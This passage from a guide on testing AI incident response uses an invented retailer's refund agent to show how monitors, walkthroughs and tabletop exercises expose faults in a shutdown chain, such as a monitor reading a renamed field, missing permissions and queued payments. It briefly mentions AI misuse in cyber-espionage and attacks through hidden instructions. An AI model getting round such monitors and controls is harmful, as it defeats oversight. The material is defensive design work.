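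*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of whether triggers catch what they should. It sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tries them on ten documented incidents. The criteria form a flowchart. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. They immediately escalate a few kinds of incident, such as AI assistance with chemical or biological weapons, even if no harm has yet occurred. For the rest, they look for a shared cause with earlier incidents, rate the harm on a five-level scale, and consider whether it crosses borders or is irreversible and whether the incident was a near miss. The outcome is to escalate, alert (share information or offer support) or discard.

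For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to find where the answer would change. Under the criteria, five of the ten incidents called for escalation, two called for an alert, and three were discarded. The criteria succeeded most clearly with a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code and met the conditions for immediate escalation. An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had caused little known harm but could have caused a great deal, and was rated an alert. The school shooting case was among the three discards because the AI company's system had not caused the danger, although the company might have detected it.

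These counts do not measure accuracy, because Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and designed the criteria themselves, and had no independent set of correct answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might make different judgements. Their explanation of why triggers miss incidents is more useful. A trigger depends on definitions, and both depend on data that somebody holds. Gomez and Machado likewise argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that triggers work only if it is clear who has which data at each point. For instance, a retailer that wants to detect wrongly refused refunds must first define "wrongly" and then record refusals as well as payments.

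Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to missed incidents, all of which could affect the refund agent.

The first is waiting for confirmed harm. If the retailer's trigger were a proven loss, the chain might not start until the monthly accounts. An earlier trigger could be a canary, a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. The Vanguard USA reports that US agencies suggest canaries for detecting agents that have gone where they should not. The retailer could create a fictitious customer with no purchases, so that any refund to that account starts the chain.

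Assessing incidents one at a time also hides harm that builds up. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and Gomez and colleagues judge that each image alone might rate only 2 or 3 on the severity scale. A $60 refund also looks minor on its own, which is why the retailer monitors the hourly total. But an agent that wrongly paid out $4,900 every hour would lose $117,600 a day without crossing the hourly limit, so the retailer needs a daily limit too.

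Some thresholds are also impossible to apply in practice. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act's threshold of "serious harm" to health because developers have no way to measure seriousness. They think California's SB 53 has clear thresholds, of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, but leaves out moderate but real harm. They prefer the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several measurable thresholds, such as 10% of users affected or a loss of more than €100,000.

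Finally, some harm has no start or end, such as when the agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims every day. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harm as banks treat fraud, by tracking losses against a baseline and acting when they exceed a set tolerance. The trigger is then an abnormal change in the rate. A new system has no baseline, though. The retailer could start with its human staff's refusal rate, but it would have to decide separately whether that rate was acceptable, because a tolerance based on past performance can make a bad record look normal.

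The trigger should not depend on what caused a crossing, because the cause matters mainly at the restart. An engineer woken at three in the morning cannot be expected to rule out an attacker before stopping the refunds, even though the US agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker induced with hidden instructions (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*).

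### Calculating the time to stop

The earlier illustration assumed that the agent lost $200 a minute. Suppose instead that a faulty update makes it approve almost every request and pay 30 refunds a minute averaging $60 each, or $1,800 a minute. It passes the $5,000 limit in under three minutes. The table shows what happens next if everyone takes the full time allowed.

| Minutes after crossing the limit | Engineer answers | Engineer does not answer |
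|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects the crossing | 1 | 1 |
| Paging tool calls the deputy | – | 16 |
| Engineer or deputy acknowledges | 6 | 21 |
| That person decides to stop the agent | 16 | 31 |
| That person revokes the credential | 18 | 33 |
| **Loss beyond the limit** | **$32,400** | **$59,400** |

In the first case, stopping takes 1 + 5 + 10 + 2 = 18 minutes, for a total of 18 × 30 × $60 = $32,400. In the second, the 15-minute wait for the deputy adds $27,000. The retailer could remove the wait by paging both people at once, but every false alarm would then wake two engineers.

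The decision takes more than half of the 18 minutes. If software revoked the credential as soon as the monitor detected the crossing, the agent would stop after three minutes and the loss would be $5,400, but customers with recalled kettles would have to wait. As a middle option, software could slow the agent to five refunds a minute while the engineer decides. With one minute at full speed and 17 at the reduced rate, the loss would be $6,900, and customers with genuine claims would still get paid, but more slowly.

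It is better to start with the loss the organisation can bear and work backwards to the time available. The Bank of England has a similar requirement for financial firms, which must set "impact tolerances", the points at which disruption becomes intolerable. Gomez and colleagues cite this as a model. If the retailer can tolerate a loss of $20,000 beyond the limit, it has about 11 minutes. The 18-minute chain therefore fails even if everyone performs perfectly, and the retailer knows this before running any test.

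The calculation counts every refund after the crossing as a mistake and assumes the retailer recovers none of the money, so it probably overstates the loss from a chain that works as planned. But it also assumes that people meet their time limits and that payments stop when the engineer revokes the credential. The tests have to check these assumptions.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Suppose a drill takes 21 minutes and the launch is on Monday. A manager who wants to launch can argue that 21 is close to 18, that the engineer was new, or that a real emergency would have made everyone faster. Each argument might be reasonable, but once the result is known, it is hard to tell the reasonable ones from excuses. The testers should therefore write down what counts as a pass and a fail before they start.

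The work of Gomez and colleagues shows that a result can depart from its rule even without commercial pressure. For most incidents, their criteria required harm of at least level 4 before escalation. They classified both the Grok images and a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users as "escalate" because the combined harm in each case was severe. Yet they report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and that the criteria had no way to combine categories. Escalation was probably right in both cases, since regulators treated the harm as serious. But the written rule does not clearly produce that answer, so the two cases are weak evidence that the rule works. If the expected outcome and the scoring method had been fixed beforehand, the mismatch would have counted as a fault in the criteria.

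For the refund agent, the retailer could write:

- Pass: the payment provider's log shows the last refund no more than 18 minutes after the crossing, every link met its own limit, and the people on the rota did the work without help from the testers.
- Fail: any link missed its limit or left no record, even if the total was under 18 minutes.
- Void: the testers' own equipment failed before the trigger reached the monitor, so they must repeat the run.
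- False alarm: in a separate run based on the kettle recall, the engineer leaves the agent running and records why.

The void category stops people from blaming an inconvenient failure on the test itself. The false-alarm run catches a chain that stops the agent at every alert, which would pass all the other tests. A good criterion can be short. SC Media suggests checking whether an organisation can, within two minutes, trace any credential an agent is using to the person who authorised it.

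Fixed criteria can lead staff to practise for the number and testers to ignore problems that the criteria do not cover. Testers should record those problems even when the run passes. If a limit proves unrealistic, the retailer may change it, provided that it records the reason and runs the test again.

### Six faults in the retailer's plan

The specification describes what the retailer intends. To compare the test methods, suppose that its actual arrangements contain six faults that nobody has noticed:

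- F1: No deputy is named. The specification calls for a deputy engineer, but the rota has no name in that position.
- F2: The on-call engineer's account lacks permission to revoke the payment credential.
- F3: The head of operations thinks that legal decides whether to tell customers, because legal has to approve the message. The legal team thinks operations decides and that its own job is to check the wording.
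- F4: The alert rule adds up a data field that a software update has renamed. It finds no values, so the total stays at zero.
- F5: Revoking the credential stops new refund instructions, but refunds already in the queue continue to pay out.
- F6: In the staging environment, a revoked credential stops working immediately. The live payment provider lets sessions that are already open continue until they expire.

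Some of these faults are visible in documents, while others appear only when people talk or software runs. They also differ in cost. With 150 refunds in the queue, F5 would add five minutes and $9,000. F4 could cost far more because the monitor is still running, so the rule about a silent monitor never applies. If the agent went wrong at night and nobody noticed for eight hours, the retailer would lose $864,000.

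One fault can also hide another. F4 stops the alert from going out, so a test of the whole chain ends at the first link and never reaches the engineer's permissions or the queue. F1 has no effect if the first engineer answers, which is likely in a drill announced in advance and held on a weekday afternoon.

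## The documented walkthrough

One way to look for faults like the retailer's six is to have a reviewer follow a single case through the plan and ask for proof at every link. Financial auditors do this with company accounts, and the best definition of the method is in PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing the internal controls behind a public company's financial reports. (PCAOB, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the auditors. A control is a check that prevents or catches errors and fraud.)

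### How auditors do it

The auditor picks one transaction, such as a sale, and follows it from its start until it appears in the company's financial records, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the people who do the work what they think the procedures require. The PCAOB recommends asking about more than the chosen transaction, so an auditor following a cash sale might also ask what happens when a customer buys on credit.

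The auditor looks for points where an error could get in and checks whether a control would stop it. The PCAOB suggests asking "what could go wrong?" before choosing which controls to test. Knight Capital's compliance department instead started from its existing controls.

The PCAOB ranks four ways auditors gather evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective.

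### Good design and good operation

The PCAOB separates the design of a control from its operation. A control is well designed if it would do its job when people with the necessary authority and competence carry it out as written. It operates effectively if it works as designed and the person responsible has that authority and competence. The retailer's rule that an engineer revokes the agent's credential within two minutes could be well designed but fail in operation because the engineer has forgotten her password.

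A walkthrough that combines asking, watching and inspecting is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design. The PCAOB accepts that it might also be enough to judge how the control operates, depending on the risk and on what the auditor did and found. Judging operation this way is harder to justify for an AI system before launch. Auditors can usually examine controls that have been running for months, and the PCAOB considers tests over a longer period better evidence. The refund agent has not yet paid any refunds, so its consequence chain has no history to examine. A clean walkthrough at this stage is mostly evidence that the plan would work if people and software did what it requires.

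A walkthrough is more reliable when it finds a fault than when it finds none. The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. For example, a missing permission is enough to fail the containment link, but an engineer who has the correct permission might still not use it in time.

### Tracing one case through the refund agent

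The reviewer starts with one boundary and one concrete case. For the invented retailer, the boundary is $5,000 of refunds in any 60 minutes. In the case, the agent starts paying 30 refunds a minute at 3 a.m. on Sunday, November 15. Because the date and time are exact, staff have to name the person on call instead of giving a job title.

Someone who did not write the plan should lead the walkthrough. The person who wrote it knows what each line was supposed to mean and may not notice that a line is incomplete. The PCAOB has a similar rule that auditors should not use the work of anyone with little objectivity or little competence. The retailer could choose an accountant from another department who is used to checking permissions and doesn't report to the head of payments.

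At each link, the reviewer asks for the document or record that must exist for the link to work. She also tests whatever she can without affecting real customers or money.

| Link | Artefact to ask for | Harmless check |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Alert rule; a week of the monitor's log | Confirm that the log has an entry for every minute |
| Alert | Rota for November 15; paging tool's contact list | Ring the numbers on the list during office hours |
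| Decide | Written authority to stop the agent | Ask the engineer to open the list of recent refunds |
| Contain | Permission record from the payment system; contract clause on the provider's emergency line | Have the engineer revoke a spare credential; call the emergency line |
| Preserve evidence | Retention settings for the payment ledger and the agent's logs | Copy one day's records |
| Notify | Notice templates; contact list; contract clause on informing the provider | Fill in a notice for the Sunday case |
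| Remedy | Rule for overpayments; list of staff who can approve payments | Work out what one sample customer is owed |
| Authorise restart | Approval form; list of tests required first | Confirm that the people who may sign still work there |

Two of these artefacts need more attention for AI systems than for ordinary software. Saul writes that AI systems create credentials that never appear in the inventories incident responders use. The reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every credential the agent holds and what each one permits. If the agent had a second credential for issuing store vouchers, revoking its payment credential would not stop it from giving away vouchers.

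Saul also recommends a reference card that lists the questions investigators will need to answer, the log that contains each answer and the search that retrieves it. He advises keeping logs for at least as long as the organisation typically takes to detect an incident, starting with the systems the business depends on most. He gives no figures on how much these preparations helped.

The reviewer finds the first fault, F1, by opening the rota, which lists no deputy for November 15. If the on-call engineer sleeps until seven, the agent runs for another four hours and pays out $432,000. Finding this fault doesn't require questioning or testing anyone, but a reviewer who read only the specification would miss it, because the specification mentions a "deputy engineer".

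F2, the engineer's missing permission, is harder to find, and whether the reviewer finds it depends on the evidence she accepts. Suppose she asks the engineer, "Can you revoke the agent's credential?" The engineer says yes and believes it, because the specification gives her that authority. The reviewer then watches the engineer log in to the payment system without any problem. But when the reviewer checks the system's permission record, she finds that the engineer's account can view refunds but cannot revoke credentials. To confirm this, an administrator creates a spare credential that no software uses. The engineer tries to revoke it, and the system refuses.

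If the retailer's access policy states that on-call engineers can revoke credentials, it only repeats the assertion in writing and may be just as wrong. The reviewer needs a current list of who can revoke credentials, exported from the system that enforces the permission.

The PCAOB would class F2 as a deficiency in operation, because the person responsible lacks the authority to carry out a properly designed control. The walkthrough exposed this operating fault, even though it could not have shown that the link operates well.

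For every link, the reviewer records what she asked for, what she saw, the date and any gap. If nobody can produce an artefact, she marks it "not seen" and treats it as a gap until someone does. Otherwise, a manager's promise to send the contract next week can end up being recorded as a pass.

### A trial of outside reviews for AI systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adapts ideas from accounting into a framework for outsiders to review AI systems. The review, called "assurance", covers both how an organisation builds and runs a system and what results from it, and is meant to help the organisation improve. The framework has a chart of responsibilities, interview questions for each role, a grading rubric and a report template. Reviewers grade the process from interviews and the outcomes from artefacts such as data, code and documentation.

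The researchers tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already decommissioned it. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. They interviewed four employees at the firm and seven people at the agency. They also gave six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their opinions.

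The interviewees described several problems. One of the firm's managers said it had built the document tool because the business was keen to show it was doing something with AI, and another employee said nobody had asked for the tool. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people but had no way to get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and one interviewee had trouble answering questions about work done long before. A reviewer of a consequence chain would have similar trouble getting answers if the engineer who set up the agent's permissions had left.

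But Kim and colleagues did not collect data, performance results or documentation in either trial. They relied on interviews. Asking people provides the weakest kind of evidence in PCAOB's ranking, and it would have missed F2. Under a strict reading of their own rules, both systems would have received the lowest rating, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". The trials are reasonable evidence that structured interviews can reveal how an AI project went wrong, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a reviewer can verify a plan for stopping a project.

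The experts generally thought the framework was sound and usable, but they had seen only a short presentation of it, and the researchers had recruited them through professional contacts and referrals. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside review, and some expected different reviewers to reach different judgements. Kim and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say that proper evidence of effectiveness would require following organisations over time.

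The rubric is more useful here than the trials, because it has a row for how an organisation responds when its AI system causes harm. The table summarises the rubric.

| Grade | Planning | What is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team has not considered how to respond | No system for detecting harm or for turning off or rolling back the model |
| Basic | The team has considered a limited range of responses, perhaps without turning off the model | Rollback procedure exists, but may be untested or have no assigned roles; no automated detection |
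| Intermediate | The team has considered turning off, rolling back or overriding the model in the likeliest and most harmful situations | Automated alerts; defined roles; tested rollback |
| Industry-Leading | The team has considered the same responses for a sufficient number of different situations | As above, with real-time monitoring and logs of incidents, decisions and outcomes |

The retailer's specification would probably earn a high grade for planning, but what it has in place would be closer to Basic, because it has an automated monitor but no named deputy, and nobody has tested revoking the payment credential. Filling the gap in the rota and correcting the engineer's permission would not be enough for Intermediate, which also requires a tested way to turn back.

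A stage of the AI system's life, such as deployment, cannot get a good rating if any item in it is weak, and the whole system gets the rating of its worst stage. This suits a consequence chain, where a good notice to customers cannot make up for a missing permission. But the pass mark is too low. A system graded Basic for its response plan can still meet "baseline expert expectations" even if nobody has tested the rollback. That might be acceptable for a tool that tags documents, where mistakes are usually slow and easy to reverse, but it is hard to defend for an agent that can pay out $1,800 a minute.

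The interview questions also don't establish who can carry out a shutdown, so a reviewer using this framework should add a request for the permission record. Reviewers ask the people who deploy a system how they know when to roll back the model and, if there is time, ask leaders what would make them shut the system down.

### What a walkthrough cannot find

A walkthrough doesn't measure time, so the 18-minute time to stop remains a calculation. The reviewer can confirm that the engineer's phone number is correct, but not that the engineer will wake up when it rings or decide within ten minutes.

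The walkthrough also puts nobody under pressure. The engineer answers questions with the specification open in front of her and no angry customers waiting. Knight's technicians might have given sensible answers in those conditions too.

The reviewer doesn't see the live system respond to a crossing, so three of the retailer's faults go undetected. The monitor logs a refund total of zero every minute. This is correct for an agent that has not started work, so the reviewer has no reason to suspect the renamed data field (F4). Revoking the spare credential doesn't expose the faults with queued refunds (F5) or open sessions (F6), because the spare has neither. The confusion over who decides to tell customers (F3) can also go undetected, since the head of operations and the legal team can both agree that the same line of the specification is right.

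Staff may also fill gaps in the records just before the review. If the reviewer announces a week ahead that she will examine November 15, someone may fill in the deputy's name for that night and leave all the other weekends blank. She can reduce this risk by asking for the whole rota and choosing the date afterwards. The PCAOB similarly has auditors vary their tests from year to year to make them less predictable.

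These gaps affect how the retailer should report the result. The PCAOB tells auditors not to report that they noted no deficiencies below the most serious level, because the audit is not designed to find all of them. The retailer's reviewer should likewise report that they saw the required artefact for seven of eight links, without claiming that the shutdown process works.

### Why it is still worth doing

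The main argument for a walkthrough is that it takes little time and setup. If the retailer's reviewer spends 45 minutes on each of the eight links, she needs six hours, plus some time from the staff she questions. She does not need a copy of the live system or a meeting with all the managers. She finds two faults that could each leave the agent running all night, and the retailer can probably correct both the same day.

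The retailer can also repeat the exercise easily, because the second reviewer can use the same list of artefacts and compare the new records with the old ones. She may not need to repeat every check. PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the control has not changed and the company keeps good control over changes to its software. But it cautions that such a control may depend on other files and data, which is the problem in F4. The retailer should therefore recheck detection after any update to the data the monitor reads, and recheck the alert and containment links whenever the people on the rota change.

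A small organisation can do all this with less paperwork. PCAOB (2009) published separate guidance for auditors of smaller companies, and its auditing standard allows less formal documents if the auditor combines questions with other evidence, such as watching the work or repeating it. The standard also allows different controls when a company has too few people to divide duties. A shop with three employees may have nobody to act as deputy at night. It could ask its payment provider to enforce a low cap on refunds, and the reviewer would check the cap's setting instead of a rota. If the owner wrote the plan, the shop's outside bookkeeper could lead the review. Saul advises starting with one AI system, which may be all a shop like this has, but the advice is sensible for larger companies too.

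## The tabletop exercise

After the walkthrough, the retailer names a deputy engineer and corrects the on-call engineer's permission. The confusion over who decides whether to tell customers (F3) remains. To expose it, the retailer has to have the head of operations and the company lawyer respond to the same event in the same room.

Two US government guides explain how to run such an exercise. NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) covers exercises within a single organisation. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), published by FEMA, the US disaster agency, gives a general method for governments, businesses and community groups. In both guides, a tabletop exercise is a discussion in which nobody operates the systems.

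### Planning the exercise

Planning starts with the objectives. Grance and colleagues want the exercise to check the content of the plan, people's roles and the points where one team depends on another. Under HSEEP, objectives should be "SMART" (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound). "All participants name the same person as the one who decides whether to tell customers" would qualify because an observer can count the answers, but "Raise awareness of AI risks" would not.

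An exercise works better with one main aim than with several, according to *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 studies. Aims can conflict when, for example, the retailer wants both to train new staff and to find out whether the chain works. The facilitator should help staff who get stuck if the aim is training, but let them struggle if the aim is to test the chain.

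The participants should be the people named in the plan. Grance and colleagues recommend separate sessions at first for senior managers and operational staff, because their responsibilities differ, followed by a combined session. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 exercises with US health departments. Chambers and colleagues report that they found some people are less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain colleagues, and recommended small groups of people with similar levels of responsibility. A small retailer may not have time for more than one session, and its misunderstandings are likely to be between departments, so it can hold just the combined session if the facilitator asks junior staff to answer before their managers.

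The facilitator leads the discussion while a second person, the data collector or evaluator, records what participants say and decide. Grance and colleagues advise writing the evaluation criteria beforehand so that this person knows what to record. HSEEP uses an exercise evaluation guide for the same purpose.

The scenario can be short. Grance and colleagues warn that participants often spend more time picking apart a long scenario than working on the objectives. Several of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed favour detailed, realistic scenarios, some with real names of people and organisations. The retailer can follow both pieces of advice by keeping the scenario to a paragraph and using its real rota, products and refund amounts.

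Immediately after the discussion, the facilitator holds a debrief, often called a "hotwash", and asks what went well, where people need training and which parts of the plan should change. Chambers and colleagues also describe a "cold" debrief a few weeks later, once participants have had time to reflect. The organisers then write an after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and what should change. In HSEEP, the report comes with an improvement plan that includes corrective actions.

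### AI exercises so far

CISA ran two early AI exercises with companies, other US agencies and international partners. The first, in 2024, lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists objectives that included examining how companies respond to a multistage AI incident and what information they could share with the government. CISA drafted a playbook for cooperation on AI security incidents and used the second exercise to test the draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. It published the playbook in January 2025.

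Testing a draft on the people who will have to use it is a good model for testing a consequence chain. But CISA's summary does not report how well participants responded or which parts of the draft failed, so it is hard to judge how much the exercises improved the playbook. The exercises also dealt with cybersecurity and cooperation between organisations, whereas most of the refund agent's chain lies within one company.

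*Test your scenario* (2026), from Australia's National AI Centre, is closer to what the retailer needs. The kit has three scenarios for businesses: a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with inaccurate citations. Each takes an hour, half of it for injects and discussion of them. The Centre suggests three to five participants, including a facilitator who need not be an expert or a manager. Participants first see the scenario on the day, and finish by agreeing on one to three actions they could realistically start within a few months.

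The kit is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but a company would need to change it before basing a launch decision on it. The Centre tells organisers to present the session as learning, not assessment, so the kit has no pass mark. A few months is also too long for the retailer if the exercise reveals a fault that should delay the launch.

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-play about an invented AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while officials are relying on it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. The guidebook recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Finding out why a system failed can take weeks, and the organisation has to do something with it in the meantime. A facilitator at the retailer could ask how customer service would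 handle refunds by hand for three weeks.

Brennen also cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The incidents predate today's agents, but they are a reason to include an ordinary malfunction in at least one scenario.

None of these three organisations reports measured results from its exercises in the documents cited here. The exercises are useful as designs, but they provide little evidence about how well companies respond to AI failures.

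### A 90-minute exercise for the refund agent

The exercise for the invented retailer has six participants: the on-call engineer, the head of operations, the lawyer, the head of payments, the finance director and the customer service manager. The evaluator is a warehouse manager with no role in the chain. The facilitator plays everyone else.

The scenario is set on Friday, November 27, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. The retailer updated its refund agent that morning. At 2 p.m. the agent's refunds pass $5,000 in an hour, and it keeps paying out $1,800 a minute. The facilitator spends the first ten minutes explaining the rules and the setting, without revealing that the update is faulty. The injects then follow this timetable.

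| Minutes | Scenario time | Inject | Question | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–22 | 2:06 p.m. | The engineer answers a page. The agent has paid $15,800 in the past hour, some of it for recalled kettles. | Do you stop the agent? What do you check first? | Decide |
| 22–34 | 2:12 p.m. | The sales director calls. He says 900 customers are waiting for refunds and asks the engineer to leave the agent on for another hour. | Who can overrule the engineer? | Decide, contain |
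| 34–48 | 3:00 p.m. | The agent is off. A journalist has seen shoppers boasting that the retailer will refund anything. She asks whether customers know they may have to repay the money, and will publish at 4 p.m. | Who decides whether to tell customers? | Notify |
| 48–60 | 4:30 p.m. | One customer has spent $240 that the agent paid him by mistake. Another is still owed $60 for a kettle. | Whom do you deal with first? Do you ask for the $240 back? | Remedy |
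| 60–70 | 6:00 p.m. | The engineers think they have fixed the fault. The head of payments is on a flight, and the sales director offers to approve the restart. | Who can approve it, and what must they see first? | Authorise restart |

The debrief takes the next 15 minutes. In the last five, the group gives each fault an owner and a deadline.

The first inject is deliberately ambiguous. A good answer from the engineer would include a quick check, such as counting how many of the latest refunds are for kettles. If she says she would call the head of payments for permission, the retailer learns that she doesn't know, or doesn't trust, the authority the specification gives her.

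The sales director's request would cost another $108,000 if every refund in that hour were a mistake. The specification gives nobody the power to overrule the engineer. Participants who know this may still hesitate to say so, so the facilitator should ask the engineer first and play the sales director with some conviction.

Before the fifth inject, the facilitator asks the head of payments to leave the room. The others must work out that the finance director is the deputy and that he needs to see test results before approving a restart. If he can't get them, the agent stays off. An answer such as "we'd reach the head of payments somehow" fails, because the head of payments is unreachable in the scenario.

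Ninety minutes is short. Grance and colleagues give two to eight hours as the typical length and at least a month for planning, although the retailer is testing only one system. Participants may also want more time. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) cites six ransomware exercises of 20 to 70 minutes that 90 decision-makers found valuable but too short. If the retailer runs out of time, it should hold a second session instead of cutting the debrief.

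### How the confusion over notification comes out

The third inject exposes F3. When the facilitator asks who decides whether to tell customers, all six participants write down an answer before anyone speaks. The head of operations writes "legal" and the lawyer writes "operations".

When the facilitator asks each to explain, he says he would wait for her decision, and she says she would wait for his draft. In a real incident, they could have waited all afternoon. The journalist would have published at 4 p.m., and the four-hour limit for telling customers would have passed at about 6:15. The specification makes the chief executive the fallback, but neither of them would have called her, because each thought the other was dealing with it.

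Writing the answers down matters because, if the head of operations had spoken first, the lawyer might have assumed he knew the plan better and agreed with him. The wording of the question matters too. If the facilitator had asked, "Do we have a process for telling customers?", both would have said yes.

The retailer can correct F3 by splitting the specification line into two tasks. The head of operations decides whether and when to tell customers, and the lawyer checks the wording within 30 minutes. In the after-action report, the evaluator records the two conflicting answers, the cause ("approval" could refer to the decision or to the wording), the new text, its owner and a deadline before launch.

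This result depended on including an inject about customers. An exercise that ended when the engineer stopped the agent would have missed F3. When choosing injects, the retailer should therefore look for links where one department has to wait for another.

### The links it tests best

Tabletop exercises are best at testing authority, judgement, notification and remedy, which depend largely on what people believe they may do and how they weigh competing demands. A permission record doesn't show whether an engineer feels able to refuse a sales director. The fourth inject, for example, has no single correct answer. The retailer might decide to write off small overpayments, but the customer service manager needs to know who can make that decision and up to what amount.

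A tabletop exercise is much weaker on the technical links. The facilitator supplies the alert, so nobody discovers that the monitor is adding up a renamed data field (F4). When the engineer says she would revoke the credential, the facilitator accepts that the agent has stopped. Participants have no reason to suspect that queued refunds would continue (F5) or that open sessions would stay active (F6). The exercise would also have missed the engineer's lack of permission (F2) if the walkthrough had not found it.

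A tabletop exercise also does not measure the time to stop. The group can spend 12 minutes discussing a decision that the engineer would have ten minutes to make, and the real decision might be faster or slower than the discussion. Facilitators also skip the dull parts, such as waiting for someone to call back.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

Researchers have plenty of evidence that participants like exercises and feel more confident afterwards, but much less evidence that exercises improve the response to a real emergency.

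The Kirkpatrick model, a common framework for evaluating training, separates four possible effects: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. At the retailer, a good reaction would be the engineer saying the exercise was useful. Learning would mean she knows she may stop the agent, changed behaviour would mean she does so when paged, and a better result would be a smaller loss.

Much of the evidence concerns how participants reacted to the exercises. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports an evaluation of national exercises in which more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia thought they were better prepared afterwards. Vykopal and colleagues (2026) ran 25 digital exercises for 743 trainees, mostly students, and reported more engagement and collaboration. They drew their lessons from questionnaires and from discussions among the instructors. Neither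 set of findings shows whether the participants handled a later incident better.

Reviews of the research have found similar limits:

- **Public health:** Ten of the 15 studies in the review by Chambers and colleagues described a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. The reviewers call the effect on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research.
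- **Disaster response:** Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, selected 29 papers, but cited only three as examples of tabletop exercises. The most common evaluation methods included questionnaires, debriefs and tests after the exercise.
- **Cybersecurity and IT:** Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, screened 140 papers and reviewed 14. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none reported using specific qualitative or quantitative research methods to do so.

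At least for tabletop exercises, the studies Mahdi and colleagues reviewed do not justify their claim that there is "no doubt" that simulation exercises are excellent for improving disaster response. Mahdi and colleagues also call for more rigorous evaluation.

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to measuring how exercises affect a real response. Health services in Manchester held two one-day exercises two months before the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, staff practised distributing and treating simulated casualties in real time. The researchers later surveyed 86 healthcare staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in the UK that year, 79 of them in Manchester. They compared the 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise with the 50 who had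 not, and interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders.

People who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who had not, with average ratings of 3.61 and 3.06. But the two groups rated their own performance in the response at 4.06 and 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also gave almost the same ratings to their organisations' command and coordination.

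The abstract calls the study "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. This overstates the evidence, because all these ratings came from the responders themselves, months after the attack. People who had found the exercises useful may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

The exercises may have helped even though the performance ratings were similar. Some interviewees said that colleagues who had missed the exercises benefited from working with people who had attended, which would narrow the gap between the groups. One responder said they had learned to keep operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries, and another credited the exercise with improving the supply of blood. These accounts are plausible, but they don't show how the same hospitals would have done without the exercises.

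The tabletop exercise, Elsa, seems to have helped less than the practical one, Socrates. Two of the five people who attended only Elsa said it made a difference to their response, compared with 19 of the 20 who attended only Socrates. This is weak evidence because the groups were very small and the two exercises attracted people with different jobs, but it fits the view that people learn more from carrying out a task than from describing it.

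Better evidence is hard to collect because large emergencies are rare. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that the US had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, yet had little systematic data on which programmes worked best. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, a mapping of European public documents, made 21 observations on exercises, learning and recovery, of which seven included evidence from a completed exercise and only one included evidence from a real event. Companies that run AI agents may be able to collect better evidence. If an agent sets off several alerts a month, its owner can compare how quickly staff respond before and after an exercise.

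To decide whether to launch, the retailer needs to know whether the plan has faults. It doesn't need to prove that the exercise will make its staff better. The two conflicting answers about customers are direct evidence of a fault. As with the walkthrough, finding no faults would prove much less, and the retailer should not treat participants' confidence afterwards as a pass.

### Reciting the plan and learning the game

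Participants can get through a tabletop exercise by reciting the plan. The engineer says she would follow the procedure and the lawyer says she would review the message, without explaining how. To prevent this, the National AI Centre suggests that when someone says, "We would check the policy", the facilitator should ask which policy, who owns it and where to find it.

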